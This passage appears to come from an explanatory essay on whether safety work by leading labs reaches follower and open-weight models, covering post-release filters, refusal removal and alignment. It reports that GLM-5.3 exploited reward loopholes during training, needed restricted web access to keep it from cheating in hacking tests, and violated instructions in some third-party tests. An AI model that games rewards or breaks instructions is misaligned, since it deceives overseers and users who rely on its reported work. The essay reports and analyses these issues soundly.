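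Closed developers can repair a model after release, but only if they are willing to, and Grok-4's score on HarmBench suggests that some are not very careful. A repair also can't undo harm that users have already done. But a leading lab's safety research can still reach a closed follower's model after release, for example as a better filter, and protect the public from everyone who uses that model. A later filter can't do this for an open-weight model, because users can run the model without it.

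Spillover to open-weight models is therefore probably close to zero now for misuse by determined criminals. It may be higher for casual misuse, because many people will use the most convenient hosted version and give up after a refusal.

### Alignment in followers' models

Alignment concerns what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it, such as whether it follows instructions and reports its work honestly. Good alignment should survive the release of weights better than refusals do, because ordinary users have no reason to remove it. For example, a company that downloads a coding agent doesn't want it to cheat.

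Followers have the same commercial reason to work on this. Z.ai studied how GLM-5.3 exploited loopholes to earn rewards during training, and tried to stop it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company used a separate AI agent to grade the model's work, and counted its verdicts on a task only if the grader had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. When Z.ai tested the finished model's hacking skills, it limited the websites the model could reach, "to prevent the agent from cheating".

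Despite these efforts, GLM-5.3 violated instructions in some of Irregular's tests. Models from leading labs do this too, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's accidents show. Nobody has published a comparison that establishes whether followers' models are worse.

Technical difficulty does not seem to be the main obstacle to fixing familiar alignment problems. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced ten of these problems in older models from Z.ai and Alibaba, using published methods and little computing power. Followers could do similar work on their current models before release. After release, users who adapt a model may accidentally undo the improvements. *Beyond the Binary* warns that standard tests often miss this damage.
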